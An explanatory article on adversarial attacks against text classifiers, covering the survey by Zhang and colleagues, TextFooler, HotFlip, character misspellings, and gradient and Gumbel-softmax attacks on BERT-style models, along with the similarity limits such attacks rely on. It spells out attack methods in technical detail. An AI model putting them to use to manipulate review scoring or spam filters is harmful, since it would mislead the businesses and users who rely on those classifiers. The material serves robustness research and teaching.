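# Adversarial examples against text classifiers, and why text defences lag behind vision defences

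## What is an adversarial text, and what did Zhang and colleagues survey?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, sport or business news, and favourable or unfavourable reviews. Many are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, although the correct answer has not changed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013. Work on text followed a few years later, and Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) published the first comprehensive survey of it, *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*.

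One film review in a standard test collection reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A neural network rated it negative. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the network rated the review positive, although the new wording is just as critical of the film. They used TextFooler, a program that tries near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, point out that many apps compute recommendation scores from customers' reviews, so anyone able to reword reviews in this way could smear a competitor or promote shoddy goods.

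For a formal definition, write f for the classifier, x for the original text and y for its correct label. Then x' is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y, x' = x + δ, f(x') ≠ y, and a person reading x' would still answer y.

The term δ is the perturbation. The plus sign comes from work on images, where pixels are numbers and δ is literally added to them. In text, it stands for an edit. The edit must also be small. Zhang and colleagues require a distance D(x, x') to stay below a threshold ε, while Jin and colleagues require a similarity score to stay above a threshold.

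Neither formula includes a human reader's judgement. The distance or similarity score is a substitute for it, and can be a poor one, because deleting a "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a review. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, define an altered example as valid only if a person would judge the stated answer correct. That requirement is better, but no program can check it while searching through thousands of candidate edits. Attackers therefore search with the formulas and consult people afterwards, if at all. When Jin and colleagues had people label film reviews, the labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92 percent of cases.

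### From words to a class score

The classifier that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built and then attacked is small enough to describe whole. It has a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words and one catch-all entry for every other word. Each word of a review is a token, the unit of text that the model takes in; other classifiers use single characters or pieces of words. The program looks up each token's entry and replaces it with a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then goes through the embeddings in order and carries a running state along, so that the effect of "rent" can depend on an earlier "wouldn't". The network averages these states over the review and computes one score z for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up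 to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The network chooses the class with the highest probability. After training on a little over 2,000 reviews, it correctly labelled all of them and 78.21 percent of about 500 unseen reviews.

Changing a word changes 128 of the network's input numbers, and therefore its output scores. If the change reverses which of "negative" and "positive" scores higher, the label flips, whether or not the new sentence makes sense. Papernot and colleagues took the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" and replaced "I" with "Excellent". The result is ungrammatical and still reads as a complaint, but the network classified it as positive.

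### What the attacker knows, wants and changes

Papernot and colleagues used a white-box attack, meaning they had access to the network's parameters. This let them compute its gradients, which give the direction in which each input number would have to move to lower the score of the current class. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's output. TextFooler, for instance, queries the victim model repeatedly and receives a label and a confidence score each time. Another black-box method is to build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the altered text also fools the real target, which it sometimes does. Wang and colleagues submitted the "Excellent" sentence to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service, and its classification changed from negative to positive as well. This single example does not show how often such attacks succeed.

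"Black-box" attacks vary widely in the access they need. One of Jia and Liang's attacks may need thousands of queries per example, each returning a full list of probabilities, while another needs only a few queries and a third needs none. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a gray-box category alongside white-box and black-box, for attackers with partial knowledge.

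Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so that f(x') = t. In terms of the loss L, the number that training reduces, the untargeted attacker looks for an x' that makes L(f(x'), y) large, and the targeted attacker looks for one that makes L(f(x'), t) small. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels, such as positive and negative for a review. They differ when there are four news topics, because getting a sports story labelled as business is harder than getting it labelled as anything other than sport.

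An attacker can change characters, words or sentences. TextFooler changes words. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a character-level example, a film review in which "terrible" has become "terrib1e", with the digit one in place of the letter l. This and a similar change to "weak" moved Amazon's sentiment classifier from 100 percent negative to 89 percent positive.

The best-known sentence-level example comes from Jia and Liang, who attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph, rather than classifiers in the narrow sense. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, it answered Jeff Dean. They call this fault overstability, because the system missed a difference that mattered. They contrast it with oversensitivity,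 in which a classifier reacts to a difference that doesn't matter, such as a synonym swap.

### Counting an attack's successes

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90 percent. An attacker ignores the ten reviews that are already wrong, tries to alter the other 90, and flips 72 of them. Eighteen reviews are still right, so accuracy under attack is 18 percent. The attack success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80 percent. It is not 82 percent, since ten of the 82 errors had nothing to do with the attack. In general,

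attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

TextFooler cut the accuracy of an LSTM classifier on long IMDB film reviews from 89.8 percent to 0.3 percent, a success rate of 99.7 percent. The accuracy of BERT, a much larger network already trained on a great deal of general text, fell from 90.9 percent to 13.6 percent, a success rate of about 85 percent.

These figures depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. TextFooler altered about 5 percent of the words and made an average of 666 queries per review against the LSTM, compared with 6 percent and 1,134 queries against BERT. It also discarded any substitution that lowered a computed similarity score too far. When Jin and colleagues dropped that rule, BERT's accuracy under attack on a set of short film reviews fell from 11.5 to 6.2 percent. The model and task were the same, but the perturbation set,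 meaning the changes the attacker can make, was larger. Two accuracies under attack are therefore comparable only if the perturbation sets and query limits match, and in this literature they often do not.

### The survey and the question of who came first

Wei Emma Zhang, Quan Z. Sheng, Ahoud Alhazmi and Chenliang Li first posted their survey in January 2019. The peer-reviewed version, *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning models in natural language processing*, appeared in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in June 2020. In it, they report that they analysed 40 representative works, drawn from everything published "since the first appearance in 2017".

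That date is wrong by a year. It comes from the preprint's statement that Jia and Liang were the first to consider adversarial examples for neural networks that process text. Jia and Liang posted their paper in July 2017, but Papernot and colleagues had posted theirs in April 2016, and Zhang and colleagues themselves review it among the white-box attacks. They also review TextFool, an attack on text classifiers that Bin Liang and colleagues posted in April 2017. Jia and Liang never claimed to be first, and they cite work from 2004 and 2005 on evading spam filters, which dealt with simpler classifiers than neural networks. Wang and colleagues credit Papernot and colleagues with the first adversarial texts, and the dates support this. The preprint's narrower statement that Jia and Liang were the first to attack reading-comprehension systems needs no correction.

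The later paper, by Jia and Liang, was more influential because its tests were broader and included people. Papernot and colleagues made their network misclassify every review it had trained on, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. They left grammar, and whether people would notice the changes, to future work. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems, whose average score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. They also gave altered paragraphs to people, whose score fell by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the approved ones.

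Zhang and colleagues searched seven leading conferences on language processing and artificial intelligence. They added preprints that they judged good and novel, usually requiring more than five citations if a preprint was over a year old. They then classified the attacks by access to the model, application, whether the attack is targeted, the level of the change, and the type of network under attack. They organise their discussion by access, within which they distinguish the following groups.

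| Access | Group | How the attack finds or makes its change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Fast gradient sign method | Uses the gradient of the loss to find influential characters or words |
| White-box | Jacobian saliency map | Measures how each output responds to each part of the input; includes Papernot and colleagues |
| White-box | Carlini and Wagner | Balances a small change against a wrong output in one optimisation problem |
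| White-box | Direction-based | Estimates how much each possible character swap would raise the loss |
| White-box | Attention-based | Alters the words or sentence to which the model gives most weight |
| White-box | Reprogramming | Learns an input transformation that makes the model do a different task |
| White-box | Hybrid | Shifts embeddings as if they were pixels, then rounds to real words |
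| Black-box | Concatenation | Appends distracting sentences; includes Jia and Liang |
| Black-box | Edit | Replaces, deletes, adds or swaps characters or words |
| Black-box | Paraphrase-based | Rewords the whole sentence |
| Black-box | GAN-based | Uses a generative network to produce natural-looking neighbours of the input |
| Black-box | Substitution | Attacks a stand-in trained to imitate the victim model |
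| Black-box | Reprogramming | As above, but learned by trial and error from the outputs |

Zhang and colleagues say there are five groups of black-box attacks but describe six, apparently because reprogramming appears under both white-box and black-box access. Reprogramming is an odd fit for either list because it gives a network a new task, such as classifying surnames instead of questions, rather than making it misclassify a text whose correct answer hasn't changed.

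A larger problem is that the white-box groups are mostly named after the technique that finds the change, while the black-box groups are mostly named after the form the change takes. Similar attacks can therefore fall into different groups. For example, Papernot and colleagues' white-box attack replaces words, as many black-box "edit" attacks do.

The white-box and black-box groups contain 27 papers in total, with 14 in the white-box groups, 15 in the black-box groups, and two counted in both. Six of the 27 concern malware detectors or medical records, where the data are discrete like text but are not language. Eleven of the 27 attack at least one topic or sentiment classifier. Zhang and colleagues separately cover attacks on systems that combine text with images or speech.

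Defences fall into two families. Adversarial training, the larger one, means training the model on inputs altered to raise its error. The other is distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed for neural networks in general. The defender trains one network, softens its output probabilities, and trains a second network of the same design on them. The softening consists in dividing every class score by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

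q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

With scores of 4 and 0 for two classes, T = 1 gives the first class a probability of 98 percent, and T = 10 gives it 60 percent. Training a network on these milder targets is meant to make it react less sharply to small changes in its input. Zhang and colleagues report only one test of the idea on discrete data, using a malware detector, and adversarial training worked better. They do not explain why, and the preprint contains a leftover drafting note about the missing explanation.

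The preprint's section on attacks, including its tables and list of datasets, runs to about 61,000 characters, while the section on defences runs to about 8,000. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, complained that the survey "shed little light" on defence. Part of the imbalance follows from the survey's stated scope, since Zhang and colleagues left out papers that merely used existing attacks to make a system more robust. Wang and colleagues, who set out to cover defence as well as attacks, found a similar imbalance. Of the 47 papers on text they collected, three dealt with testing and verification and one specialised in defence.

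## Why do image attacks not work directly on words?

Several of the white-box attacks that Zhang and colleagues list began as attacks on images. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation and one step. That step turns an image into another image, but it usually turns a sentence into a list of numbers that corresponds to no sentence.

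### One step on an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image, scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), where y is the correct label, without changing any number by more than ε. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ.

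For small changes, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

Here g_i is the gradient for the i-th number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number grows. Every number contributes its own term, and the limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Together these choices give

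δ = ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)).

The attack changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, whatever the size of its gradient, because changing one pixel does not limit how much the others can change. If the n gradient entries have an average size of m, the predicted rise in the loss is ε · m · n, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, each number adds an average of 0.00007 to the predicted loss, and all of them together add about 10.5.

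Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda by using a perturbation of ε = 0.007. After the network rescales the image, this is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For this classifier, the straight-line formula gives the exact worst-case perturbation, which raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent at ε = 0.25.

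The norm limit guarantees that no pixel moves by more than ε, but whether the classifier errs or a person overlooks the change depends on how large ε is. A step can also push a nearly white pixel past white. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how the attacker corrects this by clipping every value back into the valid range, which produces an ordinary picture.

### The same step on a word

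Like an image classifier, a text classifier turns its input into numbers, so it has a gradient. Papernot and colleagues point out that the image attack method works on any network with a differentiable loss and continuous inputs. Word embeddings lie in a continuous space, but only a finite number of points in that space correspond to words.

Suppose a toy model embeds each word as two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.7, −0.3), and the loss rises as either number falls. With ε = 0.1, the sign step moves "good" to (0.9, 0.1). No word has that embedding, so the attacker can't enter it as text. Rounding to the nearest word undoes the change, because the new point lies 0.14 from "good" and 0.45 from "fine".

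A longer step no longer rounds back to "good" once ε exceeds 0.2125. At ε = 0.3 the step reaches (0.7, −0.1), which rounds to "fine". But rounding to "fine" changes the second number by 0.5 in total, which is over the limit of 0.3, so the norm guarantee no longer holds. The attacker also calculated the rise in the loss for (0.7, −0.1), not for "fine". In this example both lie in a direction that raises the loss. In a real dictionary, with over a hundred numbers per word, the nearest word can lie in a different direction.

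The method also shifts every word's embedding at once. If the size of the shift, ε, is small, each embedding stays closest to its original word and the text doesn't change. If ε is large, many words change together. One early remedy replaced every token with the nearest neighbour of its shifted embedding, but this produced incoherent text, according to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021).

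In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried the image method on a classifier that reads single characters. The attack changed the label of a text about a Suzuki motorcycle from "means of transportation", which was correct, to "company". But it also replaced spaces with letters, so that "is a dual purpose" became "aisaaadualepurposec". When they altered only the characters with the largest gradients, most words remained recognisable, but "purpose" became "purboce" and "motorcycle" became "matorcycle".

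This classifier represents each character by a row of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the character, so "c" is (0, 0, 1, 0, …). The max norm is useless as a limit in this encoding, because a limit below 1 forbids all edits and a limit of 1 permits all of them. Replacing one character changes a one to a zero and a zero to a one, so the largest entry of δ is 1, and it is still 1 after replacing every character.

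Some later attacks avoid the problem by considering only real words or characters. Others, such as the one in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), change word embeddings only in directions that lead towards existing words.

### Do the survey's three differences hold up?

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why attacks on images don't carry over to text: images are continuous, while text is discrete; small changes are invisible in an image but noticeable in text; and changing a word may alter a text's meaning, while changing a few pixels doesn't alter a picture's. Each reason is partly true but not quite right as stated.

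Digital images are also discrete, so the difficulty with words comes from how far apart the valid values are. An 8-bit file allows only 256 levels of brightness, and the panda attack moved each value by about one level. These levels are close together and in order, so rounding a pixel moves it by at most half a level. The nearest alternative to a word can be much further away than the step calculated from the gradient.

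An attacker also can't change a word's numbers independently. The reviews that Papernot and colleagues attacked averaged 71 words, with 128 numbers per word, or about 9,100 input numbers. That would be enough for many tiny changes to add up if the attacker could set each number separately, but the attacker makes only about 71 choices, each of which fixes 128 numbers at once.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. But a reader normally sees only the altered text and has nothing to compare it with. In one of the paper's examples, BERT's label flips when "film" becomes "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". The extra letter can be spotted by comparing the two versions, but a reader who sees only the altered one has little reason to suspect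 tampering.

How much visibility matters depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that the same sentence can look normal in a kindergartner's homework but suspicious in an academic paper, and that people who download an illegally shared PDF may know it has been altered and not care. Image attacks don't always have to be invisible either. The perturbations of 0.25 on handwritten digits are a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended them by saying that people can still read the digits easily, which means the correct answer stays the same even if people notice the changes.

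Meaning is the most serious of the three. If an attacker deletes the "not" from "The film is not good", a classifier that labels the result "positive" is correct. Zhang and colleagues add that changes of meaning "can be easily detected", but "The film is good" is a normal sentence that neither a spelling checker nor a grammar checker would flag.

A large enough perturbation can also destroy an image's content. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every pixel of any picture the same mid-grey. For most photographs, though, there is a range of small ε within which no perturbation can turn a cat into a dog. Text has no such safe range, since even the smallest possible edit can reverse the meaning of a review. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore"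 would have this effect.

### How many texts would an attacker have to try?

If a gradient step doesn't lead to a word, an attacker could try out replacements instead. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the count. Each of W words can stay as it is or take one of T replacements, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. For 20 words with 10 replacements each, that is

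11^20 − 1 ≈ 6.7 × 10^20.

If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible substitutes, trying every altered version at a million queries a second would take about 21 million years. Allowing at most three changed words reduces the number of versions to 1,159,200, but a 200-word review under the same limit has about 1.3 billion.

Images have a far larger search space than text, so the size of the search can't be the whole explanation. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image can only go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3^150,528 possible images. The fast gradient sign method doesn't search through them. Its straight-line approximation gives each number a separate term, so choosing the best change for each number also gives the best combination.

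*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same shortcut exists for text. Under a straight-line approximation, each replacement has a fixed score, so the attacker can quickly pick the highest-scoring ones. But the approximation is poor, because it holds only close to the original embedding and the embeddings of synonyms may be some way off. Many networks also contain units whose response has a sharp kink, and beyond the kink the gradient at the starting point no longer applies.

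Without the approximation, the effect of each replacement depends on the others. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is then NP-hard, even for some mathematically well-behaved classifiers. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof shows that any method that always found the best attack could also solve the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

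But an attacker only needs a combination of replacements that works, not necessarily the best one. A greedy search makes one replacement at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step. Lei and colleagues show that this search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best attainable score for the attacker's chosen label if the score is submodular. Here, submodular means that a replacement never helps more after other replacements than it would have helped before them.

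They prove the condition for two simplified networks, a convolutional network without its softmax layer and a recurrent network whose running state is a single number. A classifier that changes its answer only when two particular words change together does not satisfy the condition. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) later gave the first approximation guarantee that holds in general cases. An attack that is guaranteed to reach a certain share of the best score may still fail to change the label.

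So the attacker can't be certain of the result and needs queries or computation for each text. Defenders who train on altered texts need the same queries or computation to produce them.

### What can stand in for the norm?

An image attack can use a single limit, ε, on the size of the change. Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of limit for text, which they illustrate with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" and "conpp$haaare" leaves too little overlap with the original characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar, but a reader who knows Shakespeare will suspect a change. No single number measures all four, so attackers combine several metrics.

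Edit distance compares spellings. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Another option is to count the words changed. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of different words that the two texts share by the number that appear in either. Here is how the three rate four edits of "The film is not good":

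| Altered text | Characters edited | Words changed | Jaccard coefficient | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fi1m is not good | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | still negative |
| The film is now good | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | now positive |
| The movie is not good | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | still negative |
| The film is good | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | now positive |

The first two rows have the same scores but opposite labels. Deleting "not" is a smaller change than replacing "film" with "movie", whether measured by characters edited or by shared words. These measures are quick to compute and limit how much of a text the attacker rewrites, but they don't account for what the words mean.

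Readers and classifiers can also disagree badly about how similar two words are. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) deliberately misspells important words so that a word-level classifier falls back on its catch-all entry for unfamiliar strings. Most readers will take "foolish" and "fo0lish" for the same word because they differ by only one character, but the classifier replaces the embedding of "foolish" with that of the catch-all entry.

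Cosine similarity compares embeddings instead of spellings. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers p and q:

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The cosine similarity of the toy vectors for "good" and "fine" is 0.64 / (1.02 × 0.76), or about 0.82, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. But words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning, because training gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do: people write "the worst film I have seen" and "the better film of the two". Li and colleagues found that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in word2vec, a widely used set of embeddings, so they used different embeddings. Other attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

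Attackers must still choose how similar a replacement word has to be to the original. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.9 after asking people whether the altered texts kept their meaning. The toy pair would pass at 0.5 but not at 0.9.

The same formula can compare whole sentences after a network called a sentence encoder turns each one into a list of numbers. This accounts for context, but imperfectly. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the scores from TextFooler's encoder had a correlation of 0.782 with the reference ratings, while a version of BERT trained for the task reached 0.865. Morris and colleagues settled on a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98. A threshold so close to the maximum suggests that a replacement can spoil a sentence while barely changing its encoding.

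Word Mover's Distance treats a text as a heap of words and asks how far the heap must travel to become the other text. If d_i is word i's share of the first text, d'_j is word j's share of the second, and e_i and e_j are their embeddings, the distance is

min Σ_ij T_ij ‖e_i − e_j‖, where Σ_j T_ij = d_i, Σ_i T_ij = d'_j and T_ij ≥ 0.

In Word Mover's Distance, T_ij is the amount of word i that moves to word j. When "The film is good" becomes "The film is fine", only "good" changes. It carries a quarter of the total weight and lies 0.58 from "fine", so the distance between the sentences is about 0.15. In a 100-word review, the same swap would add less than 0.006, so a fixed threshold allows more changes in longer texts. Zhang and colleagues class this as an edit distance, but it relies on embeddings, which can place words with opposite meanings close together. It also ignores word order, so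 the distance between "Good acting, not a bad script" and "Bad acting, not a good script" is zero.

Perplexity measures something else, namely how predictable a text is to a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word. For N words it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})).

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Garbled sentences have much higher perplexity than fluent ones, so a sharp rise after an edit suggests that the edit damaged the sentence. Yoo and colleagues tracked this rise with GPT-2. But low perplexity indicates fluency, not preserved meaning, so a correct but unusual sentence can have a higher perplexity than a fluent one that reverses the review's meaning.

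The choice among these limits greatly affects how vulnerable a classifier appears. Yoo and colleagues used the same greedy search to attack a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with three sources of replacement words, each with a different set of similarity tests. All three required a replacement to be the same part of speech. The attack succeeded on 39.5 percent of reviews with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings and a minimum word similarity. It succeeded on 63.2 percent with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and a sentence-encoder test, and on 93.2 percent with replacements from HowNet, another lexical database, and no minimum on word similarity. Because the word lists and the tests changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to these differences.

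## How are texts altered with access to the model's internals?

A white-box attacker can calculate a gradient for every number in a classifier's input, but the altered input must still correspond to real words or letters. One step of the fast gradient sign method seldom produces such an input. Researchers have addressed this by picking a word that lies in roughly the right direction, rounding the result to real words or letters, scoring every possible swap in advance, and letting each position hold a mixture of words until the search ends.

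### Picking a word by its direction

Papernot and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that pairs every input number with every output:

J[i, j] = ∂f_j / ∂x_i

The entry J[i, j] is the rate at which output j changes with input i. An LSTM feeds its running state back into itself, which makes these rates hard to calculate directly. Papernot and colleagues unfolded the loop into a sequence of copies of the network, one per word, and applied the chain rule along it. They differentiated the class scores instead of the softmax probabilities because the calculation is more stable that way.

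Suppose the network labels a review negative. The attacker picks a word and takes the derivative of the negative score with respect to each of the 128 numbers in that word's embedding. The sign of each derivative shows which way to move that number to lower the score. The attacker then searches the dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the current one in the directions that best match those signs, substitutes it, and checks the label. If the label is still negative, the attacker repeats this with another word. With only two classes, lowering the negative score is enough, since the probability of "positive" rises as that of "negative" falls.

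There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible patterns of 128 signs and only 10,000 words in the dictionary, so even the best candidate will usually match only some of the signs. The signs also don't show how far a replacement is from the original word. In the toy model above, the loss rises as either number falls, so "fine" matches both directions as a replacement for "good". If "dire" lay at (−0.9, −0.8), it would match them equally well, and the rule would rank the opposite of "good" level with a near-synonym. This is one reason the attack produces sentences like "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

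Zhang and colleagues describe this step as a projection onto the closest embedding, but the published algorithm compares signs. It also has no rule for which word to replace first, so the attack may change more words than necessary.

### Moving every word and then rounding

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong and colleagues (2018) shifted the embeddings of the whole text and then replaced each shifted embedding with that of the nearest word. They computed the shifts with two image attacks: the fast gradient method, which steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest move that would cross the boundary between two classes.

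The fast gradient method barely moves the embeddings of words that have little influence on the loss, so most of these words stay the same when each embedding is mapped back to the nearest word. The attacker has no direct control over which words change.

Gong and colleagues reported that their altered film reviews and Reuters news reports differed from the originals by only a few words, and that changing one word was often enough to fool the classifier. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it "lacks some crucial details", and said they would resubmit a full version, so its results are weak evidence. They used a nearest-neighbour search to round the altered word vectors to real words, and used Word Mover's Distance only to judge the quality of the finished texts. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly say in their survey that the rounding used Word Mover's Distance.

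### Scoring every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided rounding altogether by scoring only edits that lead to real text. Their main target was a classifier that reads characters, each of which it receives as a row of zeros with a single one. Replacing the letter a with the letter b subtracts 1 from the entry for a, adds 1 to the entry for b, and leaves everything else alone. In the straight-line approximation of the loss, all the other terms disappear, leaving

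change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for those two entries at that position. The entry for b has a gradient even though its value is currently zero, because the loss would still respond if that value rose slightly.

Suppose the current letter has a gradient of 0.2 and two candidate replacements have gradients of −0.1 and 0.9. The estimated changes in the loss are −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 and 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7, so the attacker chooses the second letter. If the loss was 0.4, the estimate for the new text is 1.1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so that probability should fall from 67 to 33 percent, enough to flip the label if there are only two classes.

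One run of the network and one gradient calculation are enough to score every possible swap of one character for another. For a 200-character news item and a 70-symbol alphabet, trying each swap would take 13,800 runs.

Inserting or deleting a character shifts the rest of the word, so HotFlip treats each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. Turning "past" into "pas!t" replaces "t" with "!" and the empty space after it with "t". Longer series would tend to have larger scores because they contain more swaps, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the score by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps. For "pas!t", N is 2, so they divide by 2.

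Changing one letter is often not enough to fool a classifier, so Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search to find several changes. A beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, whereas a greedy search makes only the best swap, recalculates the gradients, and continues from there. Suppose the best swap in a review is in the word "dull", with an estimated gain in loss of 0.7, and the next best is in "slow", with 0.6. A greedy search keeps only the change to "dull", and if the best follow-up adds 0.1, the total is 0.8. A beam search of width two also keeps the change to "slow", and if the best follow-up there adds 0.5, it finds a total of 1.1. With a beam width of ten and 20 changes, the search takes on the order of 200 runs of the classifier and as many gradient calculations. Calculating the exact loss of every candidate would take about 2.8 million runs for the same news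 item.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that builds word representations from characters and passes them to an LSTM. The network sorted AG News items into four topics, with an error rate of 8.27 percent on unaltered items. The attack could change up to 10 percent of the characters, but only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, which ruled out turning "mood" into "wood". Using a beam search of width ten, the attack made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90 percent confidence on more than 90 percent of the items. When 50 percent confidence in a wrong topic was enough to count as a success, the attack changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters.

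In one item about the 100th birthday of Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World, with 57 percent confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95 percent confidence, and raised the loss from 0.56 to about 3 or more. The network's internal representations may explain why such small changes matter. When "local" becomes "loral", the nearest words are "moral" and "coral", and when "talk" becomes "taln", they are "tall" and "tale". The changes affected people much less, with median accuracy falling from 87.49 percent on unaltered items to 85.71 percent on altered ones.

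HotFlip did far worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a network trained to classify sentences from film reviews. The network was convolutional, meaning that it scans a text a few words at a time. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, or 2 percent of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one of them, "good" becomes "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The rules left few replacements to try, so this low rate doesn't show that word-level classifiers are robust. TextFooler, which accepted a similarity of 0.5, had many more replacements to try.

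### Optimising a probability for every token

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) attacked transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and GPT-2. They optimised a probability distribution from which they could draw many altered texts, rather than a single text, and left the choice of real tokens until the end of the search.

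The attack starts from a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. Every entry starts at 0 except the one for the original token in each row, which starts at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a starting value of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84 percent, and 15 gives it about 99 percent.

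Drawing a token at random is a jump, and a jump has no useful gradient. Guo and colleagues replaced it with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise g to every entry and divides by a temperature T:

π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

The noise g comes from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the largest entry of Θ + g is the same as drawing a token with the intended probabilities. The softmax is a smooth version of that pick. If "dull" and "slow" are the only candidates and their entries after the noise are 2.0 and 1.5, a temperature of 1 gives a mixture of 62 percent "dull" and 38 percent "slow". At a temperature of 0.1, the mixture is 99 percent "dull", which is close to a single real word.

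The victim model receives the same mixture of the two words' embeddings. Since every step from Θ to the class scores is now smooth, the attacker can calculate how each entry of Θ affects the result and adjust the whole table at once. The quantity to minimise has three parts:

average of max(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k + κ, 0) + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · (1 − R)

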